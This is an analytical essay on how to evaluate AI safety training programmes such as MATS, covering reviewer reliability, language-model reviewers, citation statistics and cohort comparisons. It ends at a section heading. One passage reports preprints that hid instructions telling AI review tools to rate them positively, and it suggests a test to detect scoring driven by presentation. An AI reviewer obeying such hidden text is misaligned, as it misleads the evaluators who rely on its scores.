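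A panel of paid reviewers might judge research quality better than a conference does. Conference reviewers usually have several papers to read before a deadline, and a decision to accept or reject exaggerates small differences between papers near the threshold. Paid reviewers could take more time and would score papers instead of accepting or rejecting them. But they would also have to judge how useful the work is for safety, and specialists probably disagree about that more than about whether an experiment was sound.

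### What more reviewers buy

In a 2010 meta-analysis of journal peer review, Lutz Bornmann and colleagues found an average reliability of about 0.34 for a single reviewer, so 0.3 seems reasonable for planning a panel. The formula for averaging mentors' ratings, kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), shows how much each additional reviewer adds to reliability, where k is the number of reviewers and r is the reliability of one. The hours in this table are for 60 papers, at three hours per review.

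| Reviewers per paper | Reliability of the average | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 180 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 360 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 540 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 900 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1,800 |

Assigning three reviewers to each paper would take 540 hours, or 18 hours each for a panel of 30. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, that would cost $81,000. Reviewing all of MATS's roughly 220 publications this way would take 1,980 hours, about one person's working year, and cost $297,000. Either cost is small compared with the $70 million or more that Thomas-Walters estimates has gone into such programmes. Reviewers' time is scarcer than money, as Kidd pointed out, because many of the people best able to judge the work are also doing the most important research or mentoring.

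The evaluator can get more from the same 540 hours by dividing them unevenly. Two people read all 60 papers, which takes 360 hours, and three more read the best 20, which takes the other 180. The strongest papers then have five reviews each. The first two reviewers might miss an excellent paper, so the evaluator should also send any paper that one of them rates very highly to the second round.

Adding reviewers doesn't correct a mistake that all of them make. A panel reading the sparse autoencoder paper in 2023 would probably have praised it, because the most damaging evidence came later. The best reviewers might have asked for stronger baselines, but even they couldn't have known how the method would perform. If the reviewers all had the same hopes for the method, using ten instead of three would have made the score more reliable but no more accurate.

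### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read 60 papers in minutes, so it could remove most of the cost of review. MATS has already used one to score applications against rubrics, for cohort 10.0. For empirical research, it weighted research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. Judging finished research is harder than assessing applicants because it requires determining whether the claims are true.

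In 2024, the information scientist Mike Thelwall had ChatGPT score 51 of his own articles using the quality criteria of the UK's REF, then compared its scores with his. Scores from a single run had an average correlation of only 0.28 with his own, but averaging 15 runs raised it to 0.51. In a study published in 2025, he averaged 30 runs and reached 0.67, close to a useful level of agreement.

Thelwall got that result by giving the model only the title and abstract. The model did worse with the full text. Authors use an abstract to explain why their work is new and important, and a model can turn those claims into a score without checking them. An abstract rarely contains enough detail to show whether an experiment was sound. The 0.67 therefore seems to measure how well the model picks up the claims in an abstract more than how well it follows a paper's argument.

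Thelwall and Abdallah Yaghi also compared a model's scores with REF results in 34 fields. Scores for individual articles weren't available, so they used each department's average. The correlation was 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience but only 0.08 in philosophy, and it was slightly negative in clinical medicine. The REF averages are public, so the model may have learned some of them in training. The low correlation in philosophy is a reason for caution about using such scores on conceptual safety research, which consists mostly of argument.

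In 2025, Guijin Son and colleagues asked AI models to find errors in 83 papers, which contained 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Models have improved greatly at mathematics and programming since then, so these figures are probably out of date. An evaluator should repeat the test with a current model before trusting or dismissing it.

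Authors can also try to manipulate an automated reviewer. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 preprints contained hidden instructions for AI tools to give positive reviews. An evaluator can search for hidden text but can't as easily stop authors from learning which phrases raise a model's ratings.

A programme could test a model's scoring on its own alumni's papers with little effort. The evaluator makes two altered copies of each paper. The first keeps the confident abstract but has a serious error in the methods, such as test questions copied into the training data. The second keeps the methods and results but has a plainer, more modest abstract. A model that follows the argument should score the first copy much lower than the original and the second about the same. If it does the opposite, its scores reflect how persuasively the work is presented. A model that passes could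 check every paper for errors, leaving human reviewers more time to judge whether the research matters.

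## Do the measures agree?

If papers, ratings, uptake and expert review all track the same underlying quality, a programme can use whichever is easiest to obtain, probably a count of papers. Otherwise, which alumni and programmes look good depends on the measure chosen.

The most direct evidence comes from the May 2026 MATS analysis, which compares reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans with the mentor composite and with the publications in MATS's tracker.

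### Research plans against ratings and publications

MATS calculated the rank correlations separately for each cohort. The table shows them with the number of fellows in brackets.

| Cohort | Plan and mentor composite | Approximate 95% interval | Plan and having published | Plan and number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.23 (72) | 0.00 to 0.44 | 0.08 (76) | 0.03 |
| 8.0 | 0.11 (98) | -0.09 to 0.30 | -0.03 (100) | -0.04 |
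| 9.0 | 0.06 (86) | -0.15 to 0.27 | 0.04 (87) | 0.04 |

MATS doesn't give the intervals, but they can be calculated from the correlations and sample sizes. They show roughly which true correlations are compatible with each result. None of the three results is compatible with close agreement. The result for cohort 7.0 is compatible with anything from no agreement to moderate agreement, and the other two with anything from slight disagreement to weak agreement.

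MATS describes the agreement with mentors as decreasing, but even with a constant true correlation, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between cohorts 7.0 and 9.0 more than a quarter of the time. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about 0.13, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.25.

In a cohort of 100 with a correlation of 0.13, about 5 of the 20 fellows with the best plans would also be in the mentors' top 20, compared with 4 by chance. Even with a correlation of 0.44, the highest value in any of the intervals, the overlap would be only about 8 fellows.

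All six correlations with publications are close to zero, and two are negative, though MATS calls them "generally positive". A low correlation was likely in cohort 9.0 anyway, because so few fellows had published that even a perfect predictor could have reached only about 0.6.

According to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, research plans helped decide who got an extension in spring 2024, and fellows use extensions to turn their findings into publications. If later cohorts worked the same way, a good plan score could also have helped someone publish simply by getting them more funded time. The near-zero correlations suggest that this effect was small or that something offset it.

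### How unreliable scores hide agreement

Every score is partly luck, such as which reviewer happened to read the plan. Luck in one score is unrelated to luck in the other, so it pulls the correlation between them towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 times the true one. The observed 0.23 for cohort 7.0 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.46, and the 0.06 for cohort 9.0 to only 0.12. The correction also doubles the width of the intervals, to 0.00 to 0.88 for cohort 7.0, so the higher estimates are no more certain.

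The formula can also be used to calculate how much noise would explain the results. If two measures captured exactly the same quality and each had a reliability of 0.5, their observed correlation would be 0.5, which is above all three intervals. If mentors' ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the reliability of the plan scores would have to be about 0.12 or less to bring the correlation down to 0.25, the top of the pooled interval. That is much lower than the roughly 0.3 typical of a single journal reviewer. MATS reports neither reliability, so noise this extreme remains possible.

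Factors other than noise can also weaken a correlation. Some fellows seem to have shared a plan with a team, since MATS averaged scores "across team rows", but mentors rated fellows individually. Standards may also differ between topics. The title of *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) states this problem for machine learning conferences. If plan reviewers are strict about governance and mentors are strict about interpretability, the overall correlation can be low even when the two groups agree within each topic.

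### The coding test and the effect of selection

A result on the applicants' coding test shows another way to miss a real relationship. MATS used the AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well the test predicted admission. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

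| Cohort | AUC for admission | Applicants | Correlation with mentor composite | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | 499 | -0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | 894 | -0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | 924 | 0.02 | 71 |

The coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. MATS calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The test's AUC for predicting admission may partly reflect cheating rather than coding skill, because MATS gave applicants who cheated a score of zero and presumably rejected most of them.

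Selection can produce the same pattern even if coding skill helps fellows do good research. Suppose a mentor admits people whose scores for coding and research judgement add up to at least 14 out of 20. Most of those admitted will have totals close to 14, so a fellow with 9 for coding will often have about 5 for judgement, and a fellow with 5 for coding will often have about 9. If research depends more on judgement than on coding, the better programmer will tend to get the lower rating. Among everyone who applied, better programmers might still have made better fellows.

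Admission also leaves a narrower range of people to compare, which weakens correlations by itself. If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those admitted is approximately

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

MATS made about 120 offers to 2,200 applicants for cohort 10.0. If it had taken the top 5.5% on a single test with bell-shaped scores, the standard deviation of fellows' scores would be about 0.37 times that of applicants' scores (u = 0.37), and a correlation of 0.5 among applicants would fall to about 0.21 among fellows. MATS used many criteria, so the drop in correlation for any one of them is probably smaller. Fellows still had similar scores, with half the mentor composites in cohort 8.0 falling between 6.56 and 7.75.

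How much this matters depends on the question. To rank the fellows in a cohort, the correlation among fellows is the one needed, even if it is low. Testing whether plan scores and mentors' ratings measure research ability at all would require a wider range of people. The programme's records can't provide that range, because rejected applicants never write a MATS plan or work with a MATS mentor.

### Predictions from applications

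MATS also tried to predict mentors' ratings from several facts about each application, such as education, experience and the coding score. Together, these facts explained 8% of the variance in ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0.

A formula with several inputs will fit some of the noise in a small sample. MATS appears to have used five inputs for the 57 fellows in cohort 7.0. Five inputs of pure noise would explain about 9% of the variation on average, so the 8% is no evidence of a relationship. The later cohorts appear to have had nine inputs for 67 and 55 people, and the usual adjustment for this lowers their figures to about 23% and 12%.

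MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* provides a more informative comparison. Four scores that human reviewers gave the applications explained 16% of the variance in mentors' ratings in cohort 8.0 and 18% in 9.0. Automated counts of applicants' skills explained 5% and 6%, not much more than noise would. After adjustment, the human scores explain about 12% in both cohorts, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. People who read an application before the programme therefore seem to have agreed with the mentors more than people who read the research plan during it. But mentors may have seen the application scores, which could have influenced their opinions.

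The predictions of who would publish look better than they are. MATS's models had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78, but MATS tested each model on the same people it was fitted to, and warns that the figures are probably optimistic. The model for cohort 8.0 covered 21 people, ten of whom had published, and had an AUC of 0.78. By a rough calculation, a model with five useless inputs would have an AUC of nearly 0.8 in a group that small, and one with nine would have an AUC of about 0.9.

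### The missing comparison

None of the eight reports listed in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* tests whether the fellows whom mentors rated highly went on to publish more. Nor does the report on research plans, although it uses both measures. The closest result is MATS's finding that reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record helped predict both mentors' ratings and later publications, which indirectly suggests that the two measures have something in common.

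The correlation between ratings and publications can't be inferred from the published correlations. Because plan scores are nearly uncorrelated with both measures, ratings and publications could have almost any correlation from -1 to 1.

MATS could calculate the correlation in an afternoon, since an anonymous code already links each person's records. Cohorts 6.0 to 8.0 have ratings for 277 fellows, enough to estimate it to within about 0.12. A positive correlation could partly reflect extra time to publish, because a mentor's endorsement helps a fellow get an extension. MATS could limit this problem by analyzing fellows with and without extensions separately.

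### Reviewers' scores and later citations

Academic research offers much larger samples. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) looked up the citations of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014, where they had two committees review some of the same papers. After seven years, the correlation between reviewers' average scores and citations was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could trace. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

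Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. Selection probably contributed to the low correlation, since the accepted papers all had fairly high scores. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55, and correcting for that much noise would raise the 0.05 correlation only to about 0.07. The scores were probably less reliable among accepted papers alone, so the correction could be larger.

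The reviewers had also separately judged whether each paper might have a major impact. Those judgments predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also makes a paper easier to cite. If so, citation counts partly reflect clarity, which is valuable but distinct from correctness.

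In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked people who had submitted several papers to ICML 2023 to rank their submissions. Over 16 months, authors' top-ranked papers received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as their lowest-ranked ones. Among accepted papers by the same author, those with higher final review scores averaged 26 citations and those with lower scores 18, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. Author rankings and review scores were closer in how well they identified the most cited papers. Of 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by an author and 14 had the highest initial review score among an author's submissions.

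A programme could easily ask alumni to rank their own papers. But authors may promote their favourite papers harder, which would raise those papers' citations without showing that the ranking was right. A ranking also compares only one person's papers, so it can't show which alumnus does better work.

### Why institutions agree and papers don't

*In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared experts' scores from the REF, the UK's national research assessment, with citations adjusted for field and year. It covered 87,739 journal articles from across academia. The correlations were positive in all 34 fields, but ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. No field had a citation count above which every article was excellent. In 11 of the fields, experts could consult citation data when they disagreed, which may have raised the correlations there.

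In *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?* (2022), Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues also tested other signs of attention on more than 67,000 articles from the same assessment. Signs such as tweets, news stories and the number of people who saved an article in a reference manager agreed with the experts less well than citations did. Saving or tweeting an article takes much less commitment than using its method, so the result is only weak evidence about uptake that an evaluator can trace and read.

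Agreement is much stronger for whole institutions than for single papers. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (Traag and Waltman, 2018) compared the share of an institution's papers that experts gave the top grade in 2014 with the share among the 10% most cited in their field. The correlation was above 0.8 in five fields, including physics at 0.86. An earlier official report found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.4 for single papers in the same assessment.

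Both findings can be true because errors cancel out in an average. Suppose that lasting differences between institutions account for 10% of the variation in both citations and expert scores, and that everything else about a paper affects the two measures independently. The correlation is then 0.1 for single papers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it rises to about 0.92 for averages of 100 papers per institution, but only to 0.25 for averages of three papers, a plausible number for one alumnus. Evaluators can therefore have better reason to use citations to assess a large programme's average than to assess any individual in it.

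Averaging doesn't remove errors that point in the same direction. If a programme's alumni mostly work on a fashionable topic, all their papers may gain extra citations, and the average will be too high however many papers it includes. Also, the correlations come from comparisons of many institutions, while AI safety has perhaps two dozen training programmes, most of them small.

Programme totals are even easier to misread. A large institution has more citations and more top-graded papers than a small one, even if its papers are no better. In mathematics, Traag and Waltman found a correlation of 0.96 between the two totals but only 0.39 between shares. When they simulated institutions whose two measures of quality were unrelated, the totals still had a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8. A ranking of programmes by total citations would probably look like a ranking by almost any other total, because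 MATS would be near the top of both.

Experts also disagree with each other, so the agreement between citations and experts needs to be compared with the agreement between two experts. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo, 2020) used 4,560 Italian papers that two reviewers had each scored from 3 to 30. For a typical paper, citations predicted the first reviewer's score to within about 3 points, and the second reviewer's score was about as close to the first's. This comparison may favor citations, because the researchers fitted a line to turn citations into predicted scores but seem to have used the second reviewer's score as it stood. A fitted prediction can get close just by staying near the average, while a second reviewer who sees real differences between papers but uses more extreme scores will often miss by more.

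### Three ways to read the disagreement

MATS suggests that plan scores and mentors' ratings may measure different things, or that noise may dominate in samples this small. One of the measures may also be invalid, a possibility MATS doesn't list.

Noise certainly explains some of the disagreement, but it would have to be extreme to explain all of it. People are likely judging different things too. A plan can propose an important project that then fails, and a mentor may value a fellow who carries out a modest project well. NeurIPS reviewers gave noticeably different answers when asked about quality and about impact, so plans, ratings and papers probably don't all measure the same thing.

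If one of these measures is invalid, it is most likely the plan score. Plan scores barely agree with mentors or with publications, while the human scores for applications agree moderately with mentors. The mentors could still be wrong, since they and the application reviewers could share the same prejudices. As Traag and Waltman point out about citations and peer review, when two measures disagree, an independent third is needed to tell which is closer to the truth.

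For now, an evaluator shouldn't use one of these measures in place of another when judging individual alumni. This holds under all three readings, because an evaluator who relies on a noisy, off-target or invalid substitute will pick the wrong people.

### A study that could settle it

To separate the explanations, MATS would need to measure the same fellows in several ways and use each method at least twice. For two future cohorts, or about 240 people, it could have the mentor and a second supervisor rate each fellow, and send each fellow's plan to two separate sets of reviewers. A couple of years later, specialists who don't know the authors' names could review each fellow's best piece of work, while someone else records its citations and uptake.

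Raters should score soundness, originality and usefulness for safety separately. Otherwise, a low correlation could just mean that one group cared more about originality. With separate scores, each explanation for a low correlation would produce a different pattern.

| Explanation | Repeated scores from the same method | Scores from different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly noise | Disagree | Agree well after correction for unreliability |
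| Different aspects of quality | Agree | Agree on the same criterion, but not on overall scores |
| One invalid measure | May agree | The other measures agree with each other, but not with this one |

The blind reviews would be the independent third measure. If the reviewers agreed with mentors about soundness but not about usefulness for safety, for example, a programme could use mentors' early ratings for soundness and ask the specialists to judge only usefulness.

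## Can small cohorts be judged within a few years?

Separating these explanations would take years, and programmes need money sooner. AI Safety Camp, where newcomers learn by working on research projects in teams, raises funds for one edition at a time. MATS is moving to three fellowships a year. A funder deciding whether to pay for the next cohort therefore has to judge the last one before most of its papers have appeared, let alone been cited. If a few people produce most of the important research, even a funder who waits may learn little from one cohort.

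### The MATS figures by cohort

The May 2026 analysis gives these figures, with each person listed only under the latest phase they attended.

| Latest phase | Mean citations | Median publications | People with a publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 41.7 | 1 | 14 of 26 |
| 5.1 | 45.9 | 1 | 19 of 25 |
| 6.0 | 33.0 | 1 | 26 of 42 |
| 6.1 | 37.8 | 3 | 31 of 33 |
| 7.0 | 10.3 | 2 | 19 of 27 |
| 7.1 | 18.9 | 2 | 37 of 46 |
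| 8.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 of 21 |
| 8.1 | 8.3 | 1 | 47 of 75 |
| 9.0 | 2.2 | 0 | 12 of 87 |

In MATS 6.0, 26 of 42 people had published and the average was 33.0 citations. In MATS 9.0, 12 of 87 had published and the average was 2.2. Most of this gap is probably due to time. MATS warns that 6.0 fellows had about two years to publish and 9.0 fellows about six months. Even six months looks too high. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the 9.0 dates as 5 January to 27 March, and according to MATS (2026), the closing symposium was on 28 March. The analysis came out on 10 May, about four months after the fellows arrived and six weeks after they finished.

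Some of the 9.0 citations probably belong to earlier work. If the average covers all 87 people, they had about 190 citations in total, or 16 for each person with a publication. Papers begun in January are very unlikely to have collected that many by May.

Comparing 6.0 with 6.1, where 31 of 33 people had published, is misleading for a different reason. MATS reserves the extension for fellows who showed strong research potential, and anyone who stayed appears only under 6.1. The 6.0 group therefore contains only fellows who didn't apply for the extension, didn't get it, or left for a job. The gap between the groups reflects differences in ability and personal plans as well as the extra time. The 6.1 fellows had a median of three publications, against one in 6.0, but only about 15% more citations on average.

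Adding the two phases together gives a fairer comparison.

| Cohort, both phases | People | With a publication | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 65% | 43.8 |
| 6 | 75 | 76% | 35.1 |
| 7 | 73 | 77% | 15.7 |
| 8 | 96 | 59% | 6.7 |
| 9 | 87 | 14% | 2.2 |

These totals still miss people who came back for a later cohort, which may be why they show 51 people in cohort 5 while MATS reports 63 fellows. Cohorts 6 and 7 have nearly the same share of published fellows, although cohort 7 started about six months later and has less than half as many citations. The share with a publication may level off after about a year and a half. If so, evaluators could compare cohorts by that share well before they could compare them by citations.

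### Giving each cohort the same time

*Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013) points out that citation comparisons favour older papers and established researchers. Counting citations over the same period after publication removes the advantage of age. Suppose papers from a 2022 cohort now average 40 citations and papers from a 2024 cohort average 15. If the older papers averaged 12 at 24 months and the newer ones averaged 15, the newer cohort is ahead. An evaluator can reconstruct the older papers' earlier counts from the dates of the papers that cite them. The counts still need normalising for the field's growth.

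With a window of 24 months from a cohort's first day, cohort 7 can't be scored until January 2027, or cohort 9 until January 2028. If MATS keeps running three fellowships a year, it will have run five more cohorts between the end of cohort 9 and January 2028.

A 24-month window also gives papers unequal time to collect citations. A paper that appears in the third month has 21 months, while one that appears in the twentieth has four. The evaluator could instead take papers from the first 12 months and count each one's citations over its own first 12 months. This still takes 24 months in total, but it leaves out papers from the later part of a long extension. Both rules put ambitious projects at the greatest disadvantage. MATS has started a residency of 6 to 24 months for research that it says often requires years of sustained work, and a fellow who went straight into it could still be partway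 through when the window closed.

### Papers that gain recognition late

Some papers attract little attention for years and then become important. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for such papers among 22 million from across the natural and social sciences. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the paper fell below the line in between:

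B = sum over the years up to the peak of (line − actual citations) / (actual citations, or 1 if there were none)

For example, if a paper's yearly citations are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8, the straight line from the first count to the last is 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the paper's B is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. A paper whose citations rise steadily along that line has a B of 0.

Ke and colleagues found that late recognition falls on a continuous range, with no natural break between ordinary papers and extreme cases. Earlier researchers had treated it as a rare exception. One extreme case is Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, the method MATS used on its mentors' scores. Its citations rose sharply around 2002. Among the papers with the highest B, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

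Ke and colleagues see this as evidence against short-term citation counts. It is a good reason not to dismiss a particular paper after two years, especially a theoretical one, since many of the extreme cases come from mathematics and physics. It matters less for a cohort's average, because citations to the vast majority of papers peak early, and for nearly 90% of papers they had already dropped sharply from that peak. A safety paper that becomes famous after 50 years may also be recognized too late to reduce the risk it was about. MATS could check how much a short window misses by scoring its first two cohorts at 24 and 48 months and seeing whether their ranking changes.

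### How many papers a comparison needs

Even with equal time, two small cohorts can differ by chance. The number of papers needed to tell them apart depends on how widely citations vary. *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) found that normalised citation scores roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The variance of the natural logarithm was 1.3 overall and between 1.0 and 1.8 in individual fields. With a variance of 1.3, the top tenth of papers receive about 44% of all citations.

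Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so a paper with twice as many citations as another is always the same distance above it. If a typical paper in one cohort gets R times as many citations as a typical paper in the other, the number of papers needed in each cohort is

n = 2 × variance × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln R)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a 1.5-fold difference, n is 2 × 1.3 × 7.85 / 0.164, or about 125.

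| Variance of log citations | Papers per cohort for a 1.5-fold difference | For a twofold difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96 | 33 |
| 1.3 | 125 | 43 |
| 1.8 | 172 | 59 |

MATS has produced roughly 220 publications, an average of fewer than 25 per cohort, although the larger recent cohorts will probably produce more. An evaluator comparing two cohorts with 25 papers each would miss a real 1.5-fold difference about three times out of four. About one time in ten, the worse cohort would appear better.

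The formula assumes that the cohorts have the same number of papers, the same variance and comparable topics, and that the papers are independent. Papers usually aren't independent, because people write several each and share mentors, so more papers are needed than the formula suggests. The formula also leaves out papers with no citations, since zero has no logarithm, and there may be many of these after two years.

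The variance of 1.3 is uncertain for AI safety. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) supports it, reporting fits equivalent to a variance of 1.0 to 1.44. But *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) tested whether 184 fields follow a single curve, with uncited papers included. If they did, about 10% of the papers in each field would be among the most cited tenth overall. In almost a third of the fields the share was below 9% or above 11%, and the fields differed much more when citations were counted over three years instead of ten. A programme should therefore estimate the variance from similar safety papers of the right age, and treat 125 and 43 as rough guides.

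### A person's first two papers

Individuals are harder to judge than cohorts because each alumnus has few papers. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They counted each paper's citations over its first ten years and found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of their papers, from the first to the last. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper. John Fenn published his prizewinning work after Yale had forced him to retire.

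If the same rule holds for AI safety, an evaluator who looks at the first two papers by an alumnus who eventually writes 40 has a 5% chance of seeing the one that will be most cited.

The rule doesn't mean that everyone is equally likely to write an important paper. In the model that Sinatra and colleagues propose, a paper's citations are the product of the scientist's lasting ability to produce cited work, Q, and the potential of the project, p, which is largely luck:

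citations = Q × p

On the logarithmic scale, the variance was 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q, so differences between people accounted for about 18% of the total. If each paper counts as one noisy rating of its author, the formula for averaging raters gives a reliability of 0.18 for one paper, 0.31 for two and 0.82 for twenty. Two papers would put a random pair of scientists in the right order about 69% of the time, which is better than guessing but a poor basis for deciding who gets a grant.

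These figures use ten-year citations, and two-year citations are probably noisier. But the sample leaves out people who quit research early. Newcomers may vary more in ability than physicists who lasted 20 years, which would make their first papers more informative.

It is also unclear what Q measures. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that it could partly reflect a scientist's education or institution. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), Simkin argues that a model in which scientists copy citations from one another's reference lists could explain the same findings. If so, scientists with a high Q may not be doing consistently better research.

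### Judging a programme by its best results

If most of the value comes from a few people, comparing typical papers may measure the wrong thing. This issue came up in the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a forum post about the camp's possible closure. A critic found only two papers from 2022 or later on the camp's list of publications, one in a second-tier journal and one at a NeurIPS workshop, though the latest camp had 52 participants. The critic also objected to an evaluation that counted how many alumni had become researchers. They argued that because impact is heavy-tailed, the evaluators should have estimated the total value of alumni's research, including work done after the camp.

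One of the camp's organisers agreed that heavy tails matter and said a lack of very successful alumni would have been strong evidence against the camp. But the list covered only projects done at the camp, and the organiser thought most of the benefit came from the skills people gained. The organiser thought counting alumni's later research would be reasonable but much more work. In the comments on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, a researcher at Apollo Research wrote that the sixth camp had brought them into the field and that their research at the camp still influenced Apollo's work.

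If we judge programmes by their few best results, a programme with fifty forgettable projects and one that changes how developers test their models is better than a programme with fifty-one competent ones. An average on a logarithmic scale would probably reverse this ranking. Looking at the few best results is also practical, since experts can study three projects far more carefully than fifty.

Rare successes are a noisy measure of a programme's quality. Suppose major results arrive independently, at an average of λ per cohort. The probability that a cohort produces none is then e^(−λ). A programme that averages one major result per cohort will produce none in 37% of cohorts, and one that averages two will produce none in 14%. The next table compares the two programmes by their number of major results.

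| Outcome | One cohort from each | Four cohorts from each |
|---|---|---|
| The better programme has more | 61% | 85% |
| They have the same number | 21% | 6% |
| The weaker programme has more | 18% | 9% |

To detect this twofold difference with 80% power, an evaluator would need roughly two dozen cohorts from each programme. At three cohorts a year, that would take about eight years.

Comparing each programme's most cited paper also favours larger programmes. Suppose two programmes' papers are equally good and their citation counts have a log variance of 1.3, but one programme has 100 papers and the other has 25. The larger programme's most cited paper will typically have nearly twice as many citations, just because the programme has more papers. The evaluator should therefore count major results per participant or per dollar instead.

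Luck can also make an unimportant paper look like a major result. *Counting publications and citations* (2013) models this by assuming that 10% of papers in a field have high impact and that random factors make some of the others highly cited. For example, if 12 of 20 important papers and 9 of 180 unimportant ones become highly cited, then 9 of the 21 highly cited papers are unimportant. An expert who reads all 21 could remove many of those nine, but a shortlist based on citations would still omit the other eight important papers.

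More than one programme can also claim the same success. Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS with Apollo's existence, but he also came up in the camp discussion as an alumnus with many later publications. A funder who gives both programmes full credit would count Apollo twice.

Judging a programme by its best results works better for its whole history than for its latest cohort. A long record with no major result would be a bad sign, but even a good programme will commonly have single cohorts without one.

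### Pooling, faster measures and ranges

Pooling cohorts is the most direct way to get more papers. Five MATS cohorts with 25 papers each would provide the 125 needed to detect a 1.5-fold difference from another group of the same size. A smaller programme producing five papers a year, as LASR Labs did in 2024, would need more than eight years to reach even the 43 needed to detect a twofold difference. Pooling also depends on the programme staying much the same. MATS has changed how it selects fellows and has added subjects such as biosecurity, so a pooled figure may not describe the current programme.

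A compromise is to move each cohort's estimate part of the way towards the programme's average. The share of the gap to keep, on the logarithmic scale, is

w = variance between cohorts / (variance between cohorts + 1.3/n)

If real differences between cohorts are typically about 20%, a variance of 0.04, then with 25 papers w is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.052), or about 0.43. If the latest cohort's typical paper has twice the programme's usual citations, the adjusted estimate is 2^0.43, or about 1.35 times the usual number. The funder can then use the new cohort's results without treating a lucky year as a lasting improvement.

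Mentor ratings are ready when the programme ends, and outside experts could review the work soon afterwards. Every MATS 9.0 fellow contributed to a poster, and the programme lists 54 posters in six subject areas. A panel could have read all 54 by May, when the tracker had publications for only 12 of the fellows. But posters often present unfinished work, and early scores have agreed poorly with later outcomes. A five-point scale also understates the gap between good and exceptional work, as mentors' ratings do.

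The easiest improvement is to report ranges instead of rankings. MATS calculates 95% intervals for many of its results but gives none for the publication figures by cohort. Suppose one cohort's typical paper has 1.5 times as many citations as another's, and each cohort has 25 papers. If the variance of log citations is 1.3, the 95% range for the true ratio is about 0.8 to 2.8. A ranking would put the first cohort ahead, even though its typical paper could have somewhat fewer citations than the second's or nearly three times as many.

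A funder can also decide in advance which results would make it reconsider a grant. It might do so only if the whole range falls below 1, meaning that the new cohort is very probably worse than the old one. With 25 papers in each cohort, that would happen only if the new cohort's typical paper had at most about half as many citations as the old cohort's.

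## What visible output misses and what it overstates

Waiting longer and pooling cohorts gives evaluators more papers, but they still see only what alumni chose to make public. Legible output is work that an outsider can find, count and assess without private knowledge. Programmes can easily report it, but people disagree about whether relying on it is a sensible precaution or a serious mistake.

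The case for crediting only public work is that it is easier to trust, because anyone can look for errors in it, including people who want it to be wrong. If an alumnus says their best work is confidential, the people who can confirm this are mostly colleagues and employers, who may have their own reasons to praise it. When a few results account for most of a programme's value, one claimed breakthrough that nobody can check could outweigh everything the programme has published, which makes exaggeration both more tempting and more damaging. Outsiders also cannot correct secret work. Researchers found the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders because supporters of the method had published enough for others to test.

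Critics answer that people adapt to whatever evaluators count. A fellow with ten weeks may have to choose between a question that will certainly yield a paper and a more important one that may yield nothing. If the programme advertises its papers and employers ask for them, the fellow has good reason to pick the first. After several cohorts, the programme will also attract applicants who prefer safe questions. Counting papers then makes riskier, more important research rarer as well as harder to see.

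### Work that leaves no paper

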